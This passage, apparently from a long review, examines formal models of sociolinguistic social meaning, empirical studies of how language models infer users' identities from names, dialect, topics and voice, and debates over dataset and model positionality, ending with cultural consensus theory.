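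Cohn-Gordon and Qing also deal with speakers who claim only part of an identity. An adult who uses childlike speech may want to seem innocent without being taken for a child. In their model, the listener jointly infers what the speaker is like and which aspect the speaker wants to convey. If the listener is already fairly sure that the speaker is an adult, the most probable conclusion is "innocent, not young". The same reasoning fits the geek girls in California who use a British-sounding "t".

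Mockery is harder to put into a formula. The pupils Chun studied who put on a foreign accent to mock immigrants weren't claiming any part of the persona, so a listener who tried to work out which part they meant to claim would have misunderstood them.

### Equations for feelings about identities

An older formula, from affect control theory, starts from words that describe people. The sociologist David Heise founded the theory on the idea that people act to maintain the feelings their culture attaches to social roles. Researchers ask people to rate words such as "nurse" or "rude" on three scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or powerless) and activity (lively or quiet). In 1987 Averett and Heise published amalgamation equations, which predict the rating of a combination, such as "rude nurse", from the ratings of its parts. They estimated the equations from people's ratings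 of both the combinations and the parts.

The equations are essentially weighted sums. With made-up round weights, the one for evaluation might be:

evaluation of the combination = 0.6 × evaluation of the modifier + 0.5 × evaluation of the identity − 0.2

If "nurse" scores 2.5 and "rude" scores −2.5, a rude nurse scores −1.5 + 1.25 − 0.2, or −0.45. People would feel slightly negative about the rude nurse, despite their good opinion of nurses.

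Unlike Burnett's fields, which come from the analyst, these scores come from many people's ratings. But in a simple sum, changing "rude" to "polite" raises the score of a nurse, a judge and a burglar by the same amount. This is the same additive composition that fits most survey opinions, and it would miss an audience that prefers rude comedians. Three scores also capture little of what a person is like, since two very different identities can receive the same ones. The equations don't explain how anyone came to see the nurse as rude, which social meaning games try to model. The ratings also bring back a familiar problem, because researchers have usually collected them country by country.

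### Signs that not everyone can use

In Burnett's basic game every speaker can choose any variant. This is reasonable for -ing and -in', which all fluent English speakers can pronounce. But in *Beyond Personae*, Davis and Winterstein (2027) point out that many signs take years to learn. Their main example is "whom". People who want to sound educated or formal sometimes use it where traditional grammar requires "who", as in an Instagram post that thanks "everyone whom came out". The writer may impress readers who don't know the rule but seem like a poser to those who do.

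Burnett's model can include a cost for producing a variant, for example because it is longer, but every speaker pays the same cost. Davis and Winterstein add an acquisition cost, the effort of learning to use a form correctly. The higher this cost, the less likely a listener thinks it that a stranger has paid it:

prior that the speaker knows the system = 1 ÷ (1 + acquisition cost)

With a cost of 4, the prior is 20%. The listener updates it according to where the speaker used the form. Suppose that people who know the rule say "whom" in 60% of the places that allow it and 1% of those that don't, while other people say it in 10% and 5%, respectively. A correct "whom" raises the probability that the speaker knows the rule from 20% to 60%, and a misplaced one lowers it to about 5%.

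Javanese has a high speech level, Krama, which people of lower status traditionally had to use when addressing aristocrats, although few of them had learned it fully. Their mistakes revealed their background, whatever persona they hoped to project. Davis and Winterstein suggest that one reason many Javanese speakers now switch to Indonesian in formal situations is to avoid this.

A foreigner's attempt at a local accent can fail in the same way. A British doctor on the nurse's ward who adds "lah" to every sentence, believing that Singaporeans do, will mostly show that he is not Singaporean. The repaired model can represent this, but its listener no longer infers a persona directly. The listener first infers whether the speaker belongs to a group that knows a way of speaking, then infers any personal qualities from their own view of that group. This brings back, as part of the explanation,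 the broad categories that third-wave sociolinguists had moved away from.

### Meanings that nobody intended

A stranger may infer from the nurse's accent that she grew up in Malaysia, even if she is only asking where the lift is. In Burnett's game, a speaker selects signs to project a persona, so the game seems to leave out such cases. Burnett replies that the selection need not be conscious. Psychologists use similar models for vision and movement control, where people are hardly aware of making decisions.

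That reply covers unconscious goals but not the absence of a goal, and *Sociophonetics, semantics, and intention* (2020) identifies a further difficulty. The game assumes that the listener wants to believe what the speaker wants to convey. Burnett notes that the listener needn't be friendly, only keen to extract information. But an employer at a job interview wants to know whether the applicant is competent, not just which persona the applicant is aiming for. In Burnett's game, an attempt to sound intelligent should succeed once the listener recognises it, but Campbell-Kibler found that listeners who thought a speaker called Valerie was trying to sound intelligent rated her as less intelligent.

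*Sociophonetics, semantics, and intention* also cites an experiment in which Obama sounded more intelligent when he did not release the "t" at the end of words, although Americans generally associate the released "t" with learning. If the released "t" indexes "articulate" and "aloof" and the unreleased "t" indexes their opposites, the basic update cannot reproduce this result with any set of priors. The released "t" removes only an inarticulate persona and the unreleased "t" removes only an articulate one, so releasing the "t" can never make the speaker seem less articulate than not releasing it.

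The article proposes a change to the model rather than concluding that the approach is hopeless. The listener would be unsure whether the speaker meant anything by a sign and, if so, whether what the speaker meant is true. Such a listener could discount Valerie's performance. The model would then need more priors, and each one gives the researcher another way to fit the data.

Treating a pronunciation like the word "some" may have a more basic problem. *The meanings of social meaning* points out that "some" and "all" differ in what they literally assert, which lets listeners draw a conclusion from the speaker's choice. "Working" and "workin'" assert the same thing, and their social meanings come from association. The same equations can apply in both cases, but the literal meanings of "some" and "all" are in the dictionary, and there is no comparable source for an indexical field.

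### Where do the fields come from?

Burnett agrees that the game is an "empty shell" until someone specifies the properties, the fields and the relations between them, and expects ethnographers to do this. Their choices greatly affect how much a listener can learn from a sign. In the game with two pairs of properties and equal priors, hearing -ing raises the probability that the speaker is competent from 50% to 67%. *A Formal Semantics for Social Meaning*, the opening chapter of Burnett's later book, quotes a fuller field from Eckert, in which -ing is articulate or pretentious, effortful, educated and formal. If we treat these as four properties with four opposites, there are 16 personae, and -ing rules out only the one with all four opposites. Hearing -ing then raises the probability that the speaker is educated from 50% to just 53%. The richer, more realistic description makes the sign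 nearly useless purely because the game lets a sign fit any persona that shares at least one property with it.

The right field can also depend on who is listening and when. The same chapter describes experiments by Kathryn Woolard in Barcelona, where listeners judged recordings of the same people speaking Catalan and Castilian Spanish. In 1980, both native Catalan and native Castilian listeners found members of their own group more likeable when they spoke the group's language. By 2007, language no longer affected how likeable a speaker seemed, though Catalan still sounded higher in status. A single field for "speaks Catalan" that included "likeable" would have been wrong for many listeners in 1980 and for listeners in general by 2007.

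Michael Castelle suggested in 2022 that the representations language models learn could supply the fields. These are lists of numbers, like the older word embeddings, but a word's numbers change with the sentence it is in. Researchers could compare the numbers for a sentence containing "workin'" with those for the same sentence containing "working", and check whether the difference points towards words such as "friendly" or "uneducated". They could repeat this with technical terms or slang nearby, so they wouldn't have to assume that the sign always means the same thing.

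A proper test would put such fields into a social meaning game and see whether they predicted new listeners' judgements better than linguists' handwritten fields. The games described above all use handwritten fields, so they provide no evidence for or against Castelle's suggestion. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) gives large-scale statistics the more modest role of finding words and styles that deserve a closer reading in context.

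Learned fields would also inherit the biases of written text. Writers usually spell "working" the standard way even if they say "workin'", and the spelling "workin'" mostly appears where the writer wanted the reader to notice the pronunciation. Esther, the Pittsburgher who can't hear the difference between "hahs" and "house", would have no reason to write "hahs". A model trained on text would learn about that vowel mainly from people who were imitating it or talking about it.

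## What identities do language models read from names, dialects and style?

The nurse in Singapore may never tell a chatbot that she is Malaysian or Muslim, but it can respond to clues such as the name on her account, the word "sahur", or her accent if she speaks aloud. When a model adjusts its answers to an identity the user hasn't stated, researchers call it implicit personalisation.

Researchers usually test whether a language model reads identity from names, dialects and style with a version of the matched-guise experiment, which dates from 1960. In the original, people hear one speaker in two languages or dialects, believe they are hearing two people, and judge the character of each. With a language model, the experimenter keeps a request constant, changes one sign of identity, such as a name, and compares the answers. A difference shows that changing the sign affects the answer, but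 not that the model has guessed who the user is, because the change may also alter the topic, length or difficulty of the text.

### Names

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' answers with and without a name in the prompt, using 900 names from 30 countries. The models made strong assumptions about users' cultures based on their names. When several countries share a name, such as Juan, Ali or Maria, the answers mostly suited one dominant country.

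Suppose 40% of users called Maria come from one country and no other country accounts for more than 15%. A model that has to guess a single country will be right most often if it always guesses the most common one, but it will then be wrong about the same 60% of Marias every time. It could instead offer suggestions from several countries, or ask the user. The experiment has a similar limit, because it treats each country as having one culture.

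The parts of a full name can suggest different places. *Name of Thrones*, which examines how models rank students by their names, reports that Western first names raised the status of East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls. So the models responded to more than Asian origin. But we can't tell from a rank whether a model took such a student to be bicultural, richer or more American.

### Dialect

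Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of dialect, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, on 12 model versions that are now old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They put the tweets into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the adjectives that might come next.

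The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, its top adjectives were all positive. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When sentencing for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

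Training with human feedback seems to have improved only what models said about African Americans when the group was named. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. The average for the dialect barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features of the dialect separately, including the spelling "-in" for "-ing". Each evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of the features evoked them more strongly. People of many backgrounds say "workin'", and Obama apparently used it to seem friendly. The researchers measured only the strength of racial stereotypes, so we can't tell whether the models had also learned to associate "-in" with friendliness.

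Newer models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate two versions of the same tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap widened when they saw both versions side by side, as a system that ranks job applicants might. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, which Kondapally and colleagues contrast with Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people rather than a dialect, and developers may have trained models to speak well of the people without doing the same for the dialect.

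Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, came closer to testing whether a sign's meaning depends on context. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in four kinds of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. The speaker was a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Each adjective received a score:

score = log probability of the adjective after the dialect − log probability after standard American English

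A score of 0.18 means that the dialect makes the adjective about 20% more likely. When the speaker was a neighbour, Pidgin raised the probability of "foreign" by 135%, while African American English raised the probability of "shady" by 74%. So the models did not treat all non-standard English alike. The speaker's role mattered too, since African American English raised the probability of "shady" by only 23% when the speaker was a tenant. Comparing the same adjective across roles is more informative than comparing the averages for each role, because each role had its own list of adjectives.

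Abdullah and Orji also conclude that models favour standard Nigerian English in tenants and penalise it in neighbours and roommates, but their figures don't support the claim of a penalty. Negative adjectives became less likely for neighbours (−0.236) and roommates (−0.180), while positive ones barely changed (−0.018 and +0.024). The apparent penalty comes from averaging the scores for positive and negative adjectives, so when a model is less likely to call a neighbour "dangerous", this counts against the neighbour.

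The effects were also small, only modestly larger than the differences found when the researchers replaced the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue. Pidgin made roommates more likely to be described as "loud" and also as "quiet", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

### What users talk about

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates to study how users' interests affect three small open models. The conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. After an introduction, a simulated user raised six topics, such as a favourite food or a hobby. The details were neutral in some conversations (bread, for example) and all matched stereotypes of one group in others (miso soup for Asian people, for example).

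The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the model's internal numbers. For Gemma 2, the probe predicted "Asian" after 7.4% of the neutral conversations and 98.8% of the stereotypically Asian ones. For Llama 3.1, the shares were 0% and 24.6%.

Users would have had trouble noticing this, because the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked a direct question such as "What is my race?" But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

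In other conversations, users stated their identity at the start and then mentioned interests stereotypical of a different group. Stating an identity helped, but often not enough to override the stereotype. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe matched Gemma's internal state to the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and to the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. The researchers could largely restore the stated identity by adjusting the model's internal numbers. When users had not stated an identity, adjusting the numbers towards "no information" generally failed, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

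In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found that models were much less accurate at inferring users' identities from real conversations, where people rarely mention six stereotypes of the same group in a row. Across 7,481 conversations, Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, beat the simple strategy of always naming the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for the simple strategy.

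The team also added requests for advice to the end of real conversations and gave the conversations to three smaller models. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest groups was $342. Salaries recommended in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000, and the conversation's topic was the best predictor of the advice. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel than after conversations about tight budgets.

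Younger users, however, talked about job-hunting more often, and those conversations led to lower recommended salaries. A model can therefore treat age groups differently without inferring anyone's age.

### Voice

Some speech models process sound directly instead of converting it to text first, so they also receive the speaker's accent and pitch. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to ask three such models the same 40 questions in six English accents, each in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. Another language model rated the 2,880 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

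The Eastern European woman's voice got the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15, and the southern British woman's got the most helpful, averaging 3.62. Answers to the Eastern European man's voice averaged 0.38 points higher than answers to the woman's, but for American and southern British accents, the women's voices got more helpful answers than the men's. A test that varied only accent would not have shown that the gender gap reversed between accents.

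Accent by itself had no significant effect on these ratings, but when 18 people compared answers side by side, they found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful than those to the American accent. The result for Eastern European women is weaker evidence because each combination of accent and gender had only one cloned voice. All 240 answers for that group were responses to the same woman's voice, and something other than her accent may have caused the result. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three models, produced only four of the 879 answers that scored 1 or 2.

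The models could rarely name the accents. In 171 of 180 attempts, they labelled the speaker's accent mainstream American, so any effect of accent probably did not depend on the models explicitly classifying speakers in the way the question required.

### Different signs of the same group

If models inferred a group from each sign and responded to the group, different signs of the same group should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million requests to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B for medical, legal or salary advice. They used a name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement to indicate that a user was Black or white, and also compared African American English with standard English.

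They measured how far each sign shifted the answer to each request. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of sign was the same, while the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the kinds of sign differed. So the shifts depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed.

In eight of the nine model and task combinations, one kind of sign produced higher outcomes for Black users and another produced lower ones. A researcher who tested only one kind would have contradicted most of the signs about a third of the time, although the majority isn't necessarily right.

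GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when the prompt said so, but only 9.7% of the time when they wrote in African American English. OLMo 2 never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black. The dialect still affected its advice more than it affected the other models', apparently because OLMo 2 was reacting to the wording.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying the same identity, using seven models and about 10.5 million responses. The results were highly correlated, more so than in Tonneau and colleagues' study, but the choice of sign could still change the conclusions about bias. The correlations may be higher partly because Weeber and colleagues compared the results themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues compared shifts from the answer given without any sign. Two signs can shift salaries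 in opposite directions and still produce similar results, because salaries remain high for surgeons and low for cleaners.

### Do the models grasp social meaning?

Few of the experiments could have detected whether a sign's meaning changed with the situation or with neighbouring signs, as the indexical account requires:

| Study | What the sign could indicate in the test | Signs in combination |
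|---|---|---|
| Pawar and colleagues | The culture of a country | None |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Stereotyped traits, jobs or verdicts | Several features of one dialect |
| Abdullah and Orji | Different traits for each dialect and role | None, but the speaker's role varied |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) | One group, or no information | Stated identity and conflicting interests |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues | Only a better or worse answer | Accent and gender |
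| Tonneau and colleagues | Black, white or unknown | None |
| Weeber and colleagues | Only a different answer | None, because testing every combination would take too much computing |

Ji (2025) argues in *A Metasemantic-Metapragmatic Framework for Taxonomizing Multimodal Communicative Alignment* that AI research concentrates on literal meaning and general rules and neglects indexicality. In Ji's account, an indexical capacity includes recognising social associations and sometimes negotiating or denying them. The account is theoretical, but it helps to show how narrow the tests are, since they mostly measure whether an association exists.

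The result for "shady" shows that a model's associations with a dialect can depend on the speaker's role. People go further and use the situation to choose between opposite meanings, such as courtesy and mockery in the accent that Chun's pupils put on. A fair test would put the same words in a courteous scene and a mocking one and check whether a model's interpretation changed as human readers' did.

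The experiments also cover only broad categories, such as race, gender and nationality. They don't test whether a model can recognise the permanent night crew on the nurse's ward by its jargon, or notice when the nurse switches from advising a colleague to teasing her cousin.

The conversations with conflicting interests come closest to testing whether a model revises its guess about a user's identity, but their order is unusual. The user stated an identity first, and the misleading clues came later. A real user is more likely to notice a wrong guess and then correct it, and a correction that comes last may well have more effect. The interests also didn't really contradict the stated identity. A man can like designing clothes, and the model should be able to keep both facts.

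### When is a guess useful?

If the nurse asks what to cook for "sahur", a good answer leaves out pork and suggests something filling enough to last until sunset. She doesn't have to explain Ramadan first. The model only has to recognize that the word refers to a meal before a fast. If it also guesses that she is ethnically Malay and suggests only Malay dishes, it risks a mistake for little benefit.

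She could at least see that mistake and ask for Tamil recipes. But if a chatbot told her to ask for a lower salary because of her name or accent, she would have nothing to compare the figure with. In the 2025 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and be able to control whether it uses the guess. A chatbot could do this by saying "I'm assuming you are fasting", which is quick to read and easy to correct.

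Telling models to ignore such clues does not work reliably. In the 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, and this helped only with political questions. Showing users what a model has inferred about them would not catch every problem either, because there may be no inference to show when a topic or turn of phrase changes the advice directly.

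## From whose position are datasets and models built?

Suppose a stranger replies to the nurse's post with a joke about hungry nurses handing out the wrong pills, and a moderation program must classify the joke as offensive or not. Such programs learn from annotators' judgements, and an annotator who has never fasted may judge the joke differently from one who fasts every year. Researcher, dataset and model positionality all concern the standpoint behind such judgements.

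### Situated knowledge

The idea comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist epistemology whose proponents argue that marginalised people get less credit for their knowledge than they deserve. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins tells a story about a child who objects to a statue of a man beating a lion, because everybody knows a man couldn't. The child's mother replies that a man made the statue.

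In 1988 Donna Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She proposed situated knowledge as an alternative, which is partial but comes from a place that others can identify and question. The philosopher Sandra Harding called for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own background beliefs as critically as their evidence. Under both views, some accounts can still be better than others, and knowing a researcher's position helps people assess her account, just as knowing where a surveyor stood helps them check her measurements.

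Scott Cambo and Darren Gergle brought the idea to data science in 2022 as "model positionality", meaning a model's social and cultural position relative to the people it interacts with. A program that detects rude comments has such a position because somebody decided what counts as rude.

### Measuring a dataset's position

A year later, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure these positions. It took 300 examples from each of two datasets, Social Chemistry, which contains judgements of how acceptable everyday actions are, and Dynahate, which contains statements labelled as hate speech or not. Volunteers relabelled the examples on LabintheWild, a website where people join experiments to learn about themselves. In this one, they could compare their answers with those of AI systems and of people like them. The study collected 16,299 labels from 1,096 people in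 87 countries. Answers to some examples differed by group. For instance, women on average considered "telling a woman what to do" bad, while men considered it okay.

The researchers averaged each group's labels for each example, then correlated the averages with the dataset's original labels and with the models' answers. These are some of the results for social acceptability:

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Labels | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with GPT-4 |
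|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Confucian" countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. "English-speaking" would fit this table better than "Western", because the Confucian countries, which are in East Asia, scored well above Protestant Europe.

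The groups also differ greatly in size, and this affects the correlations. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 labels per example, and African-Islamic countries about one. Averaging removes individual quirks, so a large group's average tends to correlate better with the dataset:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(n × a ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × a))

Here n is the number of labels per example, a is the correlation between two members of the group, and the true correlation is the one a very large group would have. If two groups both had an a of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.77, the one with 28 labels per example would score 0.76 and the one with a single label would score 0.54. These are the actual scores of the English-speaking and African-Islamic countries, so the gap between them could appear even if the dataset suited both regions equally well.

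The gap between native and non-native speakers of English is harder to dismiss. Native speakers scored 0.76 and non-native speakers 0.62, with about seven labels per example. Adjusting for group size and agreement within each group changes these figures to about 0.77 and 0.68.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by comparing models with individual volunteers. It used the hate-speech part of the same data and three newer models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models were slightly less likely to match white and college-educated volunteers than the rest, which reverses the earlier pattern. On a set of offensive Reddit comments, the models matched white annotators slightly more. Across four datasets, the estimated probability that a model would agree with a given group stayed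 between 0.46 and 0.55. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would match any one of them far better than their group did.

The newer study tested only gender, race and education, so it did not check the regional results. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model may have little opportunity to show bias when it chooses from a few fixed labels. Open-ended tasks give it more opportunity. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) had five models invent people to match answers to personality questionnaires, and all five favoured young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners.

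### Can an annotator represent a group?

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a culture or religion, not the whole of it. A developer who hires one Malaysian annotator may therefore not get a representative Malaysian view. The volunteers' labels for social acceptability support this argument. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.20 among people from African-Islamic countries and 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries.

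If 60% of Malaysians would find a joke offensive, a single randomly chosen Malaysian annotator will give the minority's answer 40% of the time. A majority vote of five such annotators will give it 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 15%. Even when the vote matches the majority view, the resulting label doesn't show that 40% disagree.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's group helps to predict that person's labels. The researchers trained a program to predict which comments each of 5,002 American annotators would call toxic. The program had a separate component for each annotator, and the researchers then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. Predictions for women scored 62.3 out of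 100 with the real groups, 62.4 with the random ones and 62.2 with none. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

This program had already learned from other labels by the same people, so knowing their group may have added nothing. The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), also tested annotators the model had not seen. It covered 2,614 Americans who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. For annotators seen in training, giving Llama 3 8B their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it each annotator's identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, the attributes made almost no difference.

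The improvement for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of attributes was unique. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man in his late forties with a high-school education or less. His description identified him as precisely as an ID number would have, so the model could learn his habits without learning anything about Pacific Islanders.

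A country label could easily work the same way. If a project has one Malaysian annotator, a model trained to imitate "Malaysian" judgements will learn that person's habits and apply them to everyone else in Malaysia. The problem is smaller but similar with three or four annotators.

All the annotators in both studies lived in the United States, so neither study can show that nationality is useless. *Whose Norms?* found that country explained more of people's judgements than age or gender did. Country also affects what annotators know. Santy and colleagues mention "presstitute", an insult used in India, which an American might not recognise as one. Recruiting annotators from many countries works well for catching such words, but it is a poor way to learn a country's opinion unless the project recruits many people there, varies their region, religion and occupation, and keeps each person's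 labels separate.

A text's subject may be a better guide to whom to recruit. The 2023 study cites evidence that members of certain groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic. For the joke about the nurse, Muslims who fast while working shifts would be an obvious choice, whether they live in Singapore or Birmingham.

### Layers of positionality

Annotators are only one influence on a model. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that researchers should describe language models in terms of positionality instead of bias. Bias means deviation from a standard. The law may supply a standard for a loan decision, but there is no agreed standard for a story or a conversation, so calling the output biased leaves unclear what it deviates from. People can, however, locate a position, state it, take responsibility for it and dispute it.

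Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers. The lowest is the world of existing texts, from which developers select a corpus to train on. Tuning comes next, followed by the system prompt, the instructions a company adds before the user's first message. The last layers are the application with its interface and then the live conversation. In each layer, they distinguish the position of the creators, the behaviour those creators intend and the behaviour that results. The creators of C4, a large web corpus, used a filter meant to remove harmful text, but it also removed African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

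Country labelling can go wrong in every layer. Suppose a company offers a recipe chatbot in Singapore, and the nurse asks it what to eat before dawn:

| Layer | Creators' position | Intended behaviour | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Food writers who go out in the evening | Recommend places to eat | Ramadan appears mostly as evening bazaars |
| Corpus | Engineers who see web addresses but not authors | Cover Singapore by collecting .sg pages | Posts by nurses on .com sites are missing |
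| Tuning | Singaporean annotators with office jobs | Suit Singaporean users | The chatbot suggests a leisurely meal at home |
| System prompt | A manager who has never worked abroad | Make answers local | The chatbot assumes she grew up in Singapore |
| Interface | A designer with ties to one country | Keep registration short | The menu accepts only one country |
| Conversation | The nurse, who misses food from Penang | Get a recipe for the ward | She mentions Penang, and the chatbot recommends shops there |

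A test that compared the recipes with what Singaporeans eat might find nothing wrong. Separating the layers shows why one repair would not be enough. Hiring more annotators wouldn't change the menu, which would have to be improved separately from the annotators' working hours.

Outsiders would struggle to fill in such a table for a real system, because companies usually keep system prompts secret and several layers could produce the same mistake. Changing one layer at a time would help to separate their effects. The upper layers may matter a great deal, since Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which the framing of a request explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to a political test.

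### A view from everywhere?

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes that a language model's output might reflect many positions at once. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own class, race, sex or religion. People can't really forget these things, but a model has no such identity, and its training text represents people with many different ones. Neuman calls the possible result a "view from everywhere", an impartiality that comes from combining identities instead of setting them aside as Rawls did.

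Neuman treats this as a hypothesis and gives several reasons to doubt it. Affluent, literate people produce more text than others, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. A model that sounds fair may be averaging the opinions in its corpus, repeating the views of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the inclusive language that developers rewarded during tuning. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that "everywhere" always reaches the user through one corpus, one group of raters and one company's instructions, so it is still a particular position, but one whose origin is no longer visible.

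The evidence suggests that models reflect particular cultural positions. If they represented all positions equally, different models should express much the same values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were strongly aligned with the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, while BLOOM and Qwen were less so. It also found that GPT-4 was more closely aligned with human rights principles, so a model can have a recognisably Western position that many people elsewhere would defend.

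Neuman's proposed tests are useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. An experimenter could ask a model to divide unpopular night shifts between Malaysian and Singaporean nurses, then swap the nationalities while keeping everyone's circumstances the same. Replacing both nationalities with invented peoples, which Neuman calls Orins and Belans, would show whether the model was responding to the nurses' circumstances or to what it had learned about the two countries.

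### Objections to replacing bias with positionality

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that a model has no social position, since it has no lived experience and nobody can hold it responsible for its output. But they argue that it makes sense to ask where the words come from, because people treat the output as if someone were speaking and often trust it too much. They also consider whether it is right to apply a concept developed by and for marginalised people to corporate products. They answer that standpoint theorists explained why some speakers get too little credibility, and the same analysis can explain why chatbots get too much. Talk of "the model's position" could still draw attention away from the people who chose its data and instructions. Describing these creators separately reduces that danger, provided that somebody names them.

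Statements of position can also become a formality. In 2025 Ludovico Conti and Peter Seele proposed an "AI positionality statement", in which programmers would tell users their assumptions and political leanings. Santy and colleagues give their countries of origin and ethnicities in their statement, and add that they approach the subject as computer scientists who assume that positionality can be "characterized, fixed, and quantified". The second part is more useful because it identifies an assumption that readers can reject. If age, gender, race and education barely help to predict a new annotator's labels, a list of a research team's demographics probably reveals little about its choices, and a record of whom the team recruited and what it left out would reveal more.

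The most serious difficulty is that a description of a model's position can't replace a measurement when the model is used to make decisions. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants needs a number that a court can check, such as the gap between groups' hiring rates. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that the concept of bias works for decision-making systems, but they go too far in arguing that general use of a language model involves no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare. Researchers create alternative outputs whenever they change a name or dialect in a request and repeat it, and they can compare the answers even when the request is for advice in an ordinary conversation.

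## What could replace nationality as the unit of culture?

A developer who compares a model's answers for different users still needs a standard for judging those answers, and that standard usually comes from a group of people. Researchers could define the group by how its members answer questions instead of by their nationality. They could also model each person separately or choose a different group for each task.

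### Finding groups in people's answers

Anthropologists could test for a shared culture long before language models existed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) considers a fieldworker who asks people about a subject, such as diseases, without knowing the right answers or who knows them. Its method, cultural consensus theory, estimates both the right answers and how much each person knows from how much people agree. For example, tennis players will agree with one another about tennis more than other people do, because the players know the same things and the others are guessing.

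For true-or-false questions, the first step is to correct for lucky matches:

corrected agreement = 2 × share of matching answers − 1

Two of the students in the paper gave the same answer to 34 of 40 questions, or 85%, so their corrected agreement was 0.70. The theory explains this number by the two people's competence, meaning the probability that a person knows an answer instead of guessing:

corrected agreement = one person's competence × the other's competence

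The fieldworker can't tell from one pair who knows more, but four people form six pairs, which is enough to estimate each person's competence. The fieldworker then gives more weight to the more competent people when working out the answers.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions. Competence estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got the question about the star of the film *Spartacus* wrong because most of the students did. Following the majority need not be a mistake in a study of customs, since the proper wedding gift is more or less whatever most members believe it to be.

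In *Cultural consensus theory*, Weller (2007) notes that the formal model handles only categorical answers, while an informal version gives similar information with fewer assumptions. When answers are on a scale, researchers can correlate each person's answers with everyone else's.

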